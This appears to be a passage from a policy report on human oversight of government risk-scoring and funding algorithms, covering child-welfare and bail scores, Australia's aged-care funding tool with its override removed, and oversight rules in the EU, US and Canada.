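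Screeners can act on this objection in a single case by overriding the score, and they often do. According to WNYC's *The Biases Behind Predictive Algorithms for Child Welfare Tracking*, researchers at Carnegie Mellon found that Allegheny's workers disagreed with the score at least a third of the time. In the same research, Cheng and colleagues concluded that the workers' decisions had a smaller racial gap than strictly following the tool would have produced. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, by Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), examines the effects of introducing the tool. According to Haim and Vaithianathan's summary of an earlier version, racial gaps in investigations, case openings and removals shrank. The two results are compatible because Cheng's study compares workers who have the tool with the tool alone, while Rittenhouse's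 compares them with workers who have no tool. Vaithianathan led the team that built the Allegheny tool, which matters when weighing the evaluations she co-wrote.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

The strongest evidence on outcomes comes from a trial in a large Colorado county, reported by Grimon and Mills (2025) in *Better Together?*. It ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. Teams of about five social workers read each report aloud, looked up the family's records and agreed on whether to investigate. A computer randomly chose the households for which they could also see each child's score, a number from 1 to 20 based on the predicted chance of foster care within two years. The teams knew what the score predicted and that it didn't take the current allegation into account. They mentioned the score in their notes in at least 73% of cases where it was available.

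Grimon and Mills judged the results by hospital records, which neither the teams nor the tool had access to. They combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment, including injuries and exposure to drugs, into an index of harm. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose teams could see the score (p = 0.046). Injury admissions fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children (p = 0.068).

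The teams achieved this while investigating about 30% of children with or without the tool. High-scoring children were no more likely to get a visit than before, but the teams chose differently among children with similar scores. When teams had seen the score, the children they decided not to investigate went on to have fewer hospital visits (p < 0.1), which suggests that the teams had become better at recognising who was safe.

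Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams the work of piecing together a family's history and drew attention to what had changed. When teams had the tool, their discussion notes more often contained words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". Teams also seem to have asked whether another visit would help, a question about the treatment effect rather than risk. Of the children with the highest score, 30% had already had an investigation in the past year, so one more might achieve little.

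The researchers found a benefit only in an outcome from outside the agency. If they had measured good use of the tool by agreement with its scores, they would have concluded that it made no difference. They would also have found little by using the tool's target, foster-care placement, because the trial detected no significant change in placements, although it was too small to rule one out.

The result calls for some caution because the researchers chose the six hospital measures in advance, but not how to combine them. None of the six reached the usual threshold for statistical significance on its own, and the estimate for confirmed maltreatment is too imprecise to show much. The finding on race is less certain. Among children with below-average scores, Black children were 60 percentage points more likely than others to be investigated without the tool, and this gap roughly disappeared with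 it. But the trial included only 170 Black children, with as few as 23 in some of the groups compared.

The study also had no group of families whose cases were decided by the tool alone, because the law wouldn't allow it. The researchers instead estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Under assumptions that favoured the tool, teams with the score still did slightly better than the tool alone, however much investigations were assumed to help, within a realistic range. But the difference was within the margin of error, so it is plausible but unproven that people using the tool do better than the tool alone.

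Other counties have had different results. In the county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied, a technical limitation let teams see scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. In about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023, access to the score made teams somewhat less likely to investigate low-risk families. It didn't change decisions about higher-risk families, and the effects faded over time. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors saw the score during investigations. The highest-risk children received more services and more foster-care placements, and were reported for maltreatment less often afterwards. Some of that decline could come from the placements, because a child in foster care no longer lives in the home that people were reporting.

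The Colorado trial is encouraging about overrides in particular. Staff who know that a score summarises a family's past can use it for that and judge everything else themselves. But they were compensating for the model's narrow target, and the trial didn't test whether they could have that target changed.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

In child protection, a score helped in one county although staff didn't follow it. Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System has given schools accurate scores for years, with little apparent benefit. It estimates how likely each pupil in the middle grades is to finish high school on time, so that schools can help those at risk. Few people would dispute that goal, and the outcome the system predicts is close to it.

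*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system with nearly a decade of data. The system ranked pupils accurately by risk of dropping out. To estimate its effect, the researchers compared pupils whose scores fell just above or below the cutoff between two risk labels. Such pupils are nearly identical, so a difference in their graduation rates should come from the label. The label may have raised graduation by a few percent, but the data were also consistent with no effect.

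They explain that dropout is concentrated in certain schools and districts, and that pupils in the same school tend to face similar odds. A model can therefore look accurate without distinguishing between pupils in the same school. Suppose two schools have 100 pupils each, and 30 will drop out of the first and 3 out of the second. A model based only on which school a pupil attends has an AUC of 0.74, about the same as the Allegheny tool's. But a counsellor at the first school can't use it to find the 30 pupils who need help, because it gives all 100 the same score.

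Wisconsin's model uses facts about individual pupils, but Perdomo and colleagues argue that the state could direct help just as efficiently by choosing schools and districts, even if the individual predictions were very accurate and effective help existed. If poverty or a lack of teachers causes most of the dropout in a school, a list of its pupils ranked by risk is a poor guide to what to do.

A model can have the right goal and still be designed to answer the wrong question. The score identifies pupils who need help, but it may be more useful to identify schools that do. A teacher can disagree with a pupil's score, but overriding it doesn't let her move money between districts. An official in the state education department could move it, if somebody presented using the score to target help as one of several ways to spend the budget.

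### Judges and risk scores

Courts provide most of the evidence that overrides can do harm. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the cases in which a judge would see the Public Safety Assessment before deciding on release. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found in preliminary data that seeing the assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. They found tentative signs that it made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with men it rated as risky. The trial covered only one judge, as Grimon and Mills point out.

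Imai and colleagues also asked whether the tool's recommendations were too harsh. The answer depended on a value judgement, because the recommendations seemed unnecessarily severe unless one considered a new crime much worse than a needless detention. A judge who departs from such a recommendation may fully accept the tool's risk estimate but give more weight to the defendant's liberty.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), compares bail judges' overrides with the algorithm's advice. Because of selective labels, the researchers had to develop methods to estimate the missing outcomes. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these judges made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant information the algorithm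 lacked and were less likely to overreact to striking events.

Overrides can also introduce prejudice. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe Albright's research on bail in Kentucky, where the racial gap in detention grew after courts began using a risk score. Judges in whiter counties followed the score more closely, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was Black.

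The comparison with child protection shows fairly clearly that overrides helped when officials had relevant information that the model lacked, such as what a caller had just said or what the family's file really contained. They did harm when officials reacted to irrelevant details or treated similar people differently. Human oversight doesn't guarantee either result. The teams in Colorado had time to discuss each family and knew what the score left out, and the best bail judges also seem to have used helpful information of their own.

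### When an override looks like a mistake

This comparison assumes that the researchers measured overrides against the right outcome. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) show why that matters in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, a study of Virginia judges who received risk scores when sentencing people for felonies, a later stage than bail. The judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Over time, the judges appeared to use the scores less.

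This was partly because judges were lenient with young defendants, who are more likely to reoffend. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, on the view that young people are less to blame for what they do. If reoffending is the only measure, this leniency looks like a serious and repeated mistake. This is another case of omitted payoffs, and Stevenson and Doleac suggest that earlier research may have overestimated judges' errors for this reason.

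Suppose a court has 200 defendants and a supervision programme with room for 100, and the rest go to prison. Half of the defendants are young, with a 40% risk of reoffending on the programme, and half are older, with a 25% risk. If the court follows the model's risk scores, it gives the places to the older defendants, and 25 of them reoffend. If a judge gives the places to the young defendants because she thinks they deserve another chance, 40 reoffend. If a second judge does the same because he wrongly believes that young people are the safer group, 40 also reoffend. The outcome data are identical, although only the second judge has made a mistake about the facts. If a third judge draws lots, about 33 people reoffend, so he does better by the model's target than the judge who acted on principle.

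The court can still use the data to rule out some explanations. If the first judge says youth is her reason, the court can check whether she is equally lenient with Black and white defendants of the same age who face similar charges. If she isn't, youth can't be the whole reason. The court can also show her the 15 additional people who reoffended and ask whether she would make the same choices again. The second judge was trying to prevent crime, so he would presumably change his mind after seeing the same figures.

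Neither check can establish whether youth should count, or whether counting it justifies 15 more people reoffending. Those are questions for legislators or whoever sets sentencing policy. They would learn about the disagreement sooner if the court recorded a reason for every override and someone tallied them. Several hundred overrides for youth across many judges would suggest, as a single override would not, that the courts' goals differ from the one the score was designed to serve.

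## What happens when officials may not overrule the system?

The judges and social workers in the last section could all depart from a score, even if few of them could change what it measured. In Australia, staff who assess older people for government-funded home care mostly have to accept the funding level an algorithm sets, even if they think it is wrong. Since 1 November 2025, they have entered what they learn about a person into a digital questionnaire, the Integrated Assessment Tool, and the algorithm has calculated the level from the answers.

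### From interview to funding level

The money comes from Support at Home, a programme meant to help people stay out of residential care. Its eight levels range from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*, and a person placed one level too low loses between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year. SBS quotes an estimate that this means four fewer hours of care a week near the top of the scale. A second algorithm sets each person's priority category, which affects how long they wait.

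The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), a partly redacted set of internal papers, describes three steps in setting the funding level. The algorithm first accounts for what the person can do, then for how well their current help meets their needs, and finally for "compounding factors" that make their care more complicated.

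The department describes the algorithm as guided by a set of rules, and *Aged care single assessment system*, from the national audit office (ANAO), calls it "rules-based". On that description it isn't AI in the usual sense, although an official wrote in an October 2025 email that the third step uses regression equations, which analysts normally fit to data. The label makes little difference to the assessor, because somebody else decided what counts as need, how much each answer adds and where one level ends and the next begins. The same questions arise as with a predictive model, but the assessor has less power to act on what they find.

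### Experts' estimates of need

Hindustan Times explains that the best way to build such a tool is to assess many people, see what care they go on to need, and check whether those who receive it do well. There is no public evidence that anyone did this. Instead, experts used questionnaire answers to score how much support a person would need, so the tool's target is, in effect, expert opinion.

That choice is defensible because records of past care show what people managed to get, and a formula fitted to them could have repeated old shortages, as the American health-spending model did. But experts disagree, and they can share the same mistakes. According to the article, the algorithm may give systematically less than experts would, especially to people with dementia or complex needs.

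The department's main evidence is a trial that began in April 2023 and collected 22,002 assessments in three months. Taylor Fry, a consultancy, reviewed the trial data but not the model built from them. It mainly considered whether the data were fit for building a system that would run alongside funding assessments for a time without deciding anyone's funding. It called running the system this way prudent. The review's scope did not include whether the system would work well enough to remove the human decision-maker.

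The review also found that fewer than 3% of participants, at most about 660 people, completed the scales for incontinence or depression, probably because assessors use them only when a person meets certain criteria. Few people took the cognition tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded assessors how important the tests were. These gaps in the data are a reason to check whether the algorithm underrates dementia, though they don't show that it does.

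In October 2025, the department prepared answers to questions that assessment organisations might ask, including how anyone would know that the algorithm gave the correct outcome once assessors could no longer use their clinical judgement to change it. The answer first cited the 22,000 assessments. A large sample can show how well the questionnaire works across many kinds of people, but it can't show that the experts' estimates were right. According to Aged Care Guide, a Senate hearing was later told that nobody had trialled the algorithm itself before the rollout.

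### How assessors lost the override

When Taylor Fry wrote its review, the department still planned to let test results determine how much responsibility a human would keep. Two years later, the department settled the matter in version 8.1 of the assessment manual, issued the day before the new system began. The manual limits overrides to short-term services, such as end-of-life care, and to residential care. Assessors may not override the system to move somebody from level 3 to level 4 of ongoing home support. The prepared answers make no exception for First Nations people, although assessors can use culturally appropriate tests when they fill in the questionnaire.

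The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing told assessment organisations that it was acting on clear legal guidance. It said section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025 prevented anyone from recommending or approving an ongoing level other than the algorithm's. Its papers are less clear about who makes the decision. In notes exchanged on 14 October 2025, officials wrote that assessment delegates, the staff with legal power to approve services, would decide funding levels in practice. But the department's *Statement on automated administration actions*, which the Aged Care Act requires, lists these decisions as automated.

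The override button is still in the software, with a prompt for a reason. The department planned to monitor its use and to raise any use outside the guidance with the assessors' employers through contract management. It promised to be supportive while everyone adjusted. Even so, an assessor who records a disagreement about home support is breaking the guidance, which makes it harder for the department to collect the reasons that could show where the formula goes wrong.

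Aged Care Insite's *Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) reports that assessors said the tool "handcuffs" their professional judgement. Lynda Henderson, who helped design the tool, said she felt "fury" that it had become a prescriptive algorithm. Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's aged care advisory panel, compared it to Robodebt, an automated government scheme that pursued welfare debts it had often miscalculated. Aged Care Guide also reports that the department had not consulted care providers or consumer advocates before removing the override.

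### The case for consistency

The department's defence, that people with similar characteristics and needs should get the same funding, is a serious one. If assessors could change the level, a person's care might depend on which assessor visited, or on whether a confident daughter sat in on the interview. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* observes that several Australian programmes have promised to replace fallible human judgement with something fairer and more consistent. The evidence on bail judges partly supports this promise, since most judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

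An algorithm guarantees only that the same answers produce the same level of care. Two assessors seeing the same man may record different answers about his memory or choose different tests, so consistency depends on the assessors' skill. The department had not checked that all of them held the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, a summary of a Guardian report. An algorithm can also be consistently wrong, by giving everyone with the same illness too little care.

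The department adds that funding is limited, so a higher level for one person may leave less for others. On 30 June 2026, more than 106,000 people were waiting for the level of help that the system had approved for them, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. But Rebekha Sharkie, an MP from the minor party Centre Alliance, told Parliament that the government had underspent by A$1.4 billion in the last financial year, which the aged care minister, Sam Rae, blamed on providers' limited capacity. If providers can't use the money already available, the budget is a weaker reason to forbid corrections. The capacity problem would remain, though, because approving higher levels of help doesn't add care workers.

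### What the Ombudsman found

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry in April 2026 and published a 104-page report on 26 October. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that he concluded the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. According to Orange City Life, he wrote that the department had set up a legal framework without understanding important parts of it, and that it "may still not" understand them. He added that the department hadn't understood what framework it was meant to create. The department's mixed accounts of who decides a funding level are at least consistent with his criticism.

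The report also criticises what the department told the public. The department's material gave the impression that past trials and consultations had covered the current tool, when they concerned earlier versions and earlier legislation. The department had not adequately explained how the tool turns answers into results. It had therefore failed to follow a recommendation of the Robodebt Royal Commission, the public inquiry into that scheme, to explain automated decisions in plain language and publish the business rules and algorithms. It had also not met a second recommendation, for a body to monitor and audit such decisions.

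Anderson said the tool would be a "technological black box" unless the department became more open about it. A year earlier, a department official had written in an email that the algorithm was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could examine it. Both descriptions can be fair, because the formula may be simple enough for an expert to follow, but the Aged Care Rules contain only its first two steps and leave out the regression equations. The department published more about the algorithm on 6 October 2026, and the Ombudsman said it was not yet clear whether outsiders could use this material to reproduce a person's result.

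One complaint in the report came from the family of a mother with a progressive neurological disease. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* reports that she faced a wait of 10 to 11 months despite considerable needs. The case shows how a disputed result can affect a family, but not how often the algorithm is wrong. The Ombudsman didn't test whether its results were clinically correct or count how many people received wrong ones. His findings therefore concern the law, the explanations and the supervision of the system, and he called for an independent clinical evaluation.

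One of his ten recommendations was to change the law so that delegates could substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for complex cases.

In November, a Senate committee also called for a change in the law to let clinicians override the algorithms at the point of assessment, one of 19 recommendations in its interim report. The Senate had already passed an opposition bill to restore the override. According to HelloCare (2026), the bill would also require notices to explain how the tool was used and let people assessed since November 2025 seek reassessment. The bill then stalled when the government moved to shut down debate, Aged Care Insite reports.

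### Corrections and appeals

Assessors and applicants already have some ways to change a result, and the government has promised others. Most of these ways apply to one person's case at a time.

| Route | Who starts it | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | A delegate, within 42 days of the decision | An error in the assessment |
| Reconsideration | The older person or a registered supporter, within 28 days of the notice | That person's decision |
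| Escalation, announced in July 2026 | An assessor, who refers the case to the department | The result in a complex case |
| Exceptional-circumstances review, expected in January 2027 | Not yet clear | The result in an exceptional case |
| Override, as the Ombudsman recommends | A delegate | One person's result, on clinical grounds |
| Amendment of the rules | The government | The result for everyone the rule affects |

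Suppose an assessor records that a woman can shower alone when she can't. Correcting that answer may raise her level for the right reason. But if all the answers are accurate and the formula gives too little weight to her dementia, there is no answer to correct. The caseworker in the rent-aid example has the same problem with a family about to leave its home without an eviction filing, because nothing in the family's file is false.

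An assessor who can't change the level might be tempted to change the answers instead, such as by recording that the woman needs help with meals when she doesn't. That could get her the right level, but her record would be false. If many assessors did this, the data would show people with worse disabilities receiving higher levels, and the algorithm would appear to work well. The department has said it will monitor results and update the algorithm, so it needs accurate records of the cases where assessors disagree with the level.

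Appeals have helped some people. In the review requests whose outcomes Aged Care Guide lists, reviewers confirmed the original decision in 92 cases and varied it or set it aside in 132. Another 215 people withdrew their requests, and 102 requests had no legal standing. Reviewers therefore changed 59% of the decisions they ruled on. This high rate isn't the algorithm's error rate, because people who are content with their level, or who got more than they need, have no reason to appeal.

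Applicants have difficulty arguing that the formula itself is wrong. They often don't know the reasoning behind their score, and the department reads the law as allowing only one level for a given set of answers. A reviewer bound by those rules can find an error in the assessment, but can't decide that dementia should count for more. Even if an appeal succeeded on other grounds, the next person with the same answers would still get the same level.

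### When software limits discretion

A change in the law might not be enough to restore assessors' discretion. In 2022, Parliament gave officials more freedom to decide whether to cut off job seekers' payments, but nobody added this step to the software. iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* reports that the system went on cancelling payments automatically, without officials considering whether it should. The error went unnoticed for about 17 months, and the responsible department took almost 10 more to pause the cancellations. In home care, by contrast, the software has an override button, but the department reads the law as forbidding its use.

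The United States Social Security Administration offers a subtler example. Examiners in state offices decide whether applicants qualify for disability benefits, and software called eCAT (the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool) takes them through the agency's steps. These include checking whether the applicant is working, how severe their condition is and whether they could do any other job. The examiner can still allow or deny the claim, but eCAT limits which lines of reasoning they can record.

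When officials may not overrule the system, an examiner is less likely to skip a step, and whoever hears an appeal can see how the decision was reached. The limits on examiners also often come from the law. Under the Social Security Act, for example, an applicant who could do a job doesn't qualify for disability benefits merely because no employer would hire them. An examiner who thinks this is unfair to a 58-year-old labourer with a bad back can't award benefits for that reason, and shouldn't be able to.

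But it would be useful for the agency to know if hundreds of examiners thought so. If the form has no place for the objection, they will leave it out or fit their reasoning under an accepted heading, and a later count of recorded reasons will show no disagreement with the rule. An Australian assessor who disagrees with the outcome of a case can't change it, while an American examiner can reach either outcome as long as the reasons fit the form. In both systems, the people who could change the rule won't learn of objections to it unless officials can record them somewhere else.

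### What an override would fix

Nobody has published the Australian algorithm's error rate, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose the algorithm gives 900 of 1,000 people the right level and puts the other 100 one level too low. Assessors who may override it raise 60 of those 100, but they also raise 45 of the 900 who were already at the right level. The number of wrong results falls from 100 to 85. If the assessors had raised only 40 of the 100, the number would have risen to 105. When an algorithm is usually right, even a 5% rate of needless overrides can cancel out much of the benefit of the correct ones.

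A simple count treats both errors as equally bad. If officials think that leaving somebody short of care is twice as bad as giving somebody a level too much, the original 100 errors count as 200. With the less perceptive assessors, 60 people are still short of care and 45 get too much, for a weighted total of 165. The override is then worth having even though it raises the number of errors from 100 to 105. If each level is worth A$10,000, however, the 45 needless increases cost A$450,000 a year, enough to fund about 42 people at the lowest level.

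Now suppose that the 100 people placed too low all have dementia, because the formula gives it too little weight. The better assessors correct the level for 60 of them, but the other 40 have the same needs and stay too low. The overrides have helped most of the group, but they have also created the unequal treatment that the department wanted to prevent. A higher weight for dementia would help all 100 and treat them alike. But the department needs to hear from assessors to discover that the weight is wrong, and it would easily notice 60 overrides that all gave dementia as the reason.

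Consistency and discretion are therefore easier to combine than the department's argument suggests. The department could allow overrides on clinical grounds, require a written reason for each, and have a second clinician check a sample of both the changed and the unchanged results. This would limit careless or biased overrides and show which kinds of case need a different rule. The government can change a rule for a whole group, as it did in June 2026 when it announced that people with motor neurone disease would get priority access to aged care, so their assessors no longer have to argue for faster access in each case.

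The government has also ordered an independent review of how the system sets funding levels and priority, and expects to publish it in the first half of 2027. The reviewers could ask clinicians to assess a random sample of people without seeing the algorithm's results, which would give a first estimate of how often clinicians' assessments differ from the algorithm's. But those assessments would be expert opinions, like the ones the tool was built to match. To find out whether a funding level is enough, somebody would have to follow the people who received it and see how many fell, went into hospital or had to leave home.

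## What do laws and review procedures require?

In Australia, the rules stop assessors from changing a funding level they think is wrong. Most other governments that regulate decision support instead want a person to look at each result, which can protect someone whose file contains a mistake. Other rules determine whether anyone must also examine the model's target, the error weights or the age of the training data, and most of these rules apply before the system handles its first case.

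### Forty-one policies on human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that are "solely" automated. Fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and ten of those concern US criminal-justice risk scores or Allegheny County's child-protection tool. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. None defines this precisely, but they suggest the person should be able to disagree with the system, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information.

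Green objects, based on the kinds of experiments and court studies described earlier, that people can't do what these policies expect of them. He concludes that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt bad systems. He adds that a ban on solely automated decisions leaves out most of the systems that anger the public, because a judge or caseworker already signs the decision.

A 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court shows how oversight can make a doubtful system acceptable. The court let judges consider COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they used their discretion and the scores came with a list of known concerns. It upheld the sentence in that case because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. As Green points out, there is no reason to use a score that is not allowed to change any sentence. If it does change sentences, the court should have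 asked whether it was good enough to be used that way.

Human oversight can also shift blame from a system to the people using it. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

According to Green, some guidance treats constant agreement with a system as a sign that the decisions are really automated. But an override rate is a poor measure of oversight. If a model is wrong about 50 of 1,000 applicants, an official who overrides it 100 times to prove her independence must be wrong in at least 50 of those cases. Her override rate also doesn't show whether she has asked if the model predicts the right thing.

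### Justify first, then ask the public

Green proposes that agencies justify a system before they adopt it. An agency would first have to show that the use isn't one the government should ban outright. It would then have to show how much discretion the decision needs and how reliable the algorithm is, including whether anyone can validly measure the outcome of interest. The agency could rely mainly on the algorithm if the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is reliable. People should decide alone if the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable. They should also decide alone in mixed cases, unless research shows that the algorithm helps them.

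The research would start with laypeople in a laboratory and then move to practitioners, and monitoring would continue after launch. The agency would also publish its justification and wait for approval. Green's model for cities is the surveillance ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, under which departments must report on a proposed technology and the council votes after a public meeting. Federal and state agencies could publish their plans for comment, as they do with new regulations.

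Some evidence since Green wrote is more favorable to human oversight, notably the Colorado trial, and he had already acknowledged that Allegheny's screeners overrode many errors. He also cites an earlier version of the Virginia sentencing study as evidence of harmful overrides, but the harm is less clear if the judges were deliberately lenient with young defendants.

None of this answers his objection about legitimacy. If the caseworker in the city offering rent aid catches every wrong prediction, her good work makes it harder to argue that the city should stop using its model to predict filings.

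A small city can hardly afford the two rounds of experiments Green proposes, and until they are finished it will probably keep its waiting list, which nobody has tested either. Green answers that a city can reject an algorithm without leaving things as they are, but somebody has to find the alternative. The experiments could also approve the wrong model if researchers score the caseworkers against eviction filings. Green's requirement that the outcome be valid protects against this, so validity needs to be checked before the experiments, and the council needs to see the result in plain words.

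### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits. A later amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. She must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, or stop the system. Understanding a model's limits ought to include knowing its target. But Article 14 gives her powers only over the system's operation and individual outputs, and she has no right to an answer if she thinks the target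 is wrong.

Article 27 comes closer because it applies before use. Public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI for credit scores or for life and health insurance must assess the effect on fundamental rights. If the rent-aid city were in the EU, it would have to describe how it will use the ranking, for how long and how often, which groups the ranking will affect, and how it could harm them. It would also have to explain how staff will oversee the model and what the city will do if the harm occurs, then notify the regulator of the results. An official who seriously asks who might be harmed could discover the families without a lease. But the article doesn't require anyone to compare eviction filings with homelessness, so an official could also complete the form by writing that a caseworker approves every award.

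The Act addresses the target most directly in an annex on technical documentation, which requires developers to record what the system is "designed to optimise for", along with their main design choices and assumptions. Article 10 also covers their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. An honest developer of the rent-aid model would have to write "eviction filings". Regulators can demand this documentation, but the city has no automatic right to it. The city receives instructions for use, which cover the intended purpose, accuracy and known risks. For most systems of this kind, developers also certify their own compliance, so an outsider may read the documentation only after something has gone wrong. A city can require earlier access in its contract with the developer.

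### When a person's involvement counts

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". Where an exception allows such decisions, people can usually ask for a human to step in and can contest the result. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when accepting or refusing a customer. An agency therefore can't assume it is outside Article 22 just because an employee signs the decision letter.

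The right still covers only an individual decision about one person. If the rent-aid city turns a family down, the family could ask an official to review its case, but rechecking its low score would confirm that a filing is unlikely. Article 35, a separate part of the GDPR, requires an impact assessment for high-risk processing of personal data. The assessment must cover whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to its purpose, so a reviewer could ask why preventing homelessness requires a model that predicts filings.

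In March 2025 the Dutch data protection authority consulted the public on how organisations can make human intervention meaningful. Its draft covered the people who intervene, the design of the technology, the working process, and governance. These are sensible conditions for reviewing a case carefully, and they address some of the failures in the experiments, such as a lack of time or authority. But an official working under all these conditions could still be reviewing an accurate prediction of the wrong outcome.

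In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, disputes assumptions that make weak oversight look adequate. These include, for example, that a system will be used only in the conditions it was designed for, that it will hand unusual cases to a human, and that a person and a machine together do better than either alone. Another is that a decision isn't automated if a human supervises it. The EDPS counters this with the example of police in Durham, England, where officers had the final say on custody but often followed a risk score. Where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS wants organisations to presume that the system is deciding by itself and to design the oversight accordingly.

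The paper is mainly about supervision while a system runs, but one of its examples concerns a system's goal. In 2020 Ofqual, England's exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise grades based on each school's past results. About 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. A person could have corrected one student's grade without changing the assumption that that year's students resembled their predecessors. Ofqual's external advisory group might have disputed the assumption, but it had no power to change the algorithm. When the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm, Ofqual asked for non-disclosure agreements.

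### The US federal memo

In the United States, memorandum M-25-21 from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has governed federal agencies' use of AI since April 2025. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions with a legal or other significant effect on rights or safety. The memo lists many uses that are presumed to qualify, including risk scores in law enforcement and decisions about federal benefits.

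For high-impact AI, agencies must test the system before use, train its operators, monitor it and give people a chance to appeal. They must also complete an impact assessment, which covers more than individual outputs. In it, they must state the system's purpose and its expected benefit compared with the existing process, summarise the training data and explain why the data suit that purpose. Someone in the agency who took no part in developing the system reviews the assessment. The official who accepts the risk receives the reviewer's comments and signs the assessment.

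The memo also requires agencies to update the assessment "using target variables that anticipate real-world outcomes", but it doesn't define this phrase. The OMB may only have meant that agencies should measure results in the real world, but an independent reviewer could reasonably cite the phrase when asking whether a recorded outcome matches the one that matters. The memo doesn't mention error weights. An agency has to estimate costs and savings, but it doesn't have to state how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one missed case.

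What the memo requires depends on whether a system counts as high-impact. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, accuses the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) of avoiding the category by pointing to human review. In its inventory, DHS lists several tools as not high-impact on the ground that staff don't rely fully on the output, although the memo presumes that tools in these categories are high-impact. One is a border surveillance tower that detects people and alerts agents. DHS says the tower merely reports an object it was trained to detect. Froude, an analyst at the advocacy group Democracy Forward writing in a personal capacity, replies that agents can't watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where they go.

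Under the memo, a use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight", so human review alone doesn't exempt it. DHS has to argue instead that the output isn't a principal basis for the decision. According to a footnote, AI can contribute to a sensitive decision without being a principal basis for it, but the memo gives no test for when this is the case. An agency could supply some evidence by recording how often agents respond to alerts and how often they act without one.

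The loophole predates the current administration. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the Biden-era memo also used the words "principal basis" to define AI that affects rights. DHS does classify at least one enforcement tool as high-impact, its face-matching app Mobile Fortify, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The EU has a similar exemption for systems that don't materially influence a decision, but the exemption doesn't cover any system that profiles people. A European agency therefore couldn't use it for a score that ranks applicants by their personal circumstances.

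Even a willing agency needs staff for the reviews. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rudolf Rojas, an IT and security official at the Agriculture Department, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because the department no longer had the resources. He was talking about AI agents and network tools, which he wanted to give minimal privileges and monitor continuously, not about decisions on farm loans or food aid. An adviser at Customs and Border Protection argued for keeping humans in the loop at the same event. Still, the memo's requirements for oversight, training and appeals take staff time, and officials at an agency that loses staff may keep signing off without checking.

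### Canada's directive

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making sets stricter requirements when the stakes are higher. Before launching a system, a federal department completes a questionnaire about the decision, its reasons for automating it, the data and the likely effects, and publishes the result. The answers place the system at one of four impact levels. In the 2021 version that Green quotes, decisions with a high or very high impact must include points where a human intervenes, and a human must make the final decision.

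From the second level up, the department also needs a peer review by qualified experts. This review is a better stage for disputing a target than the final decision, because the reviewers see the design and no applicant is waiting for an answer. But how much they can dispute depends on what the department gives them, and reviewers who receive only accuracy figures for the rent-aid model have no reason to object to its target.

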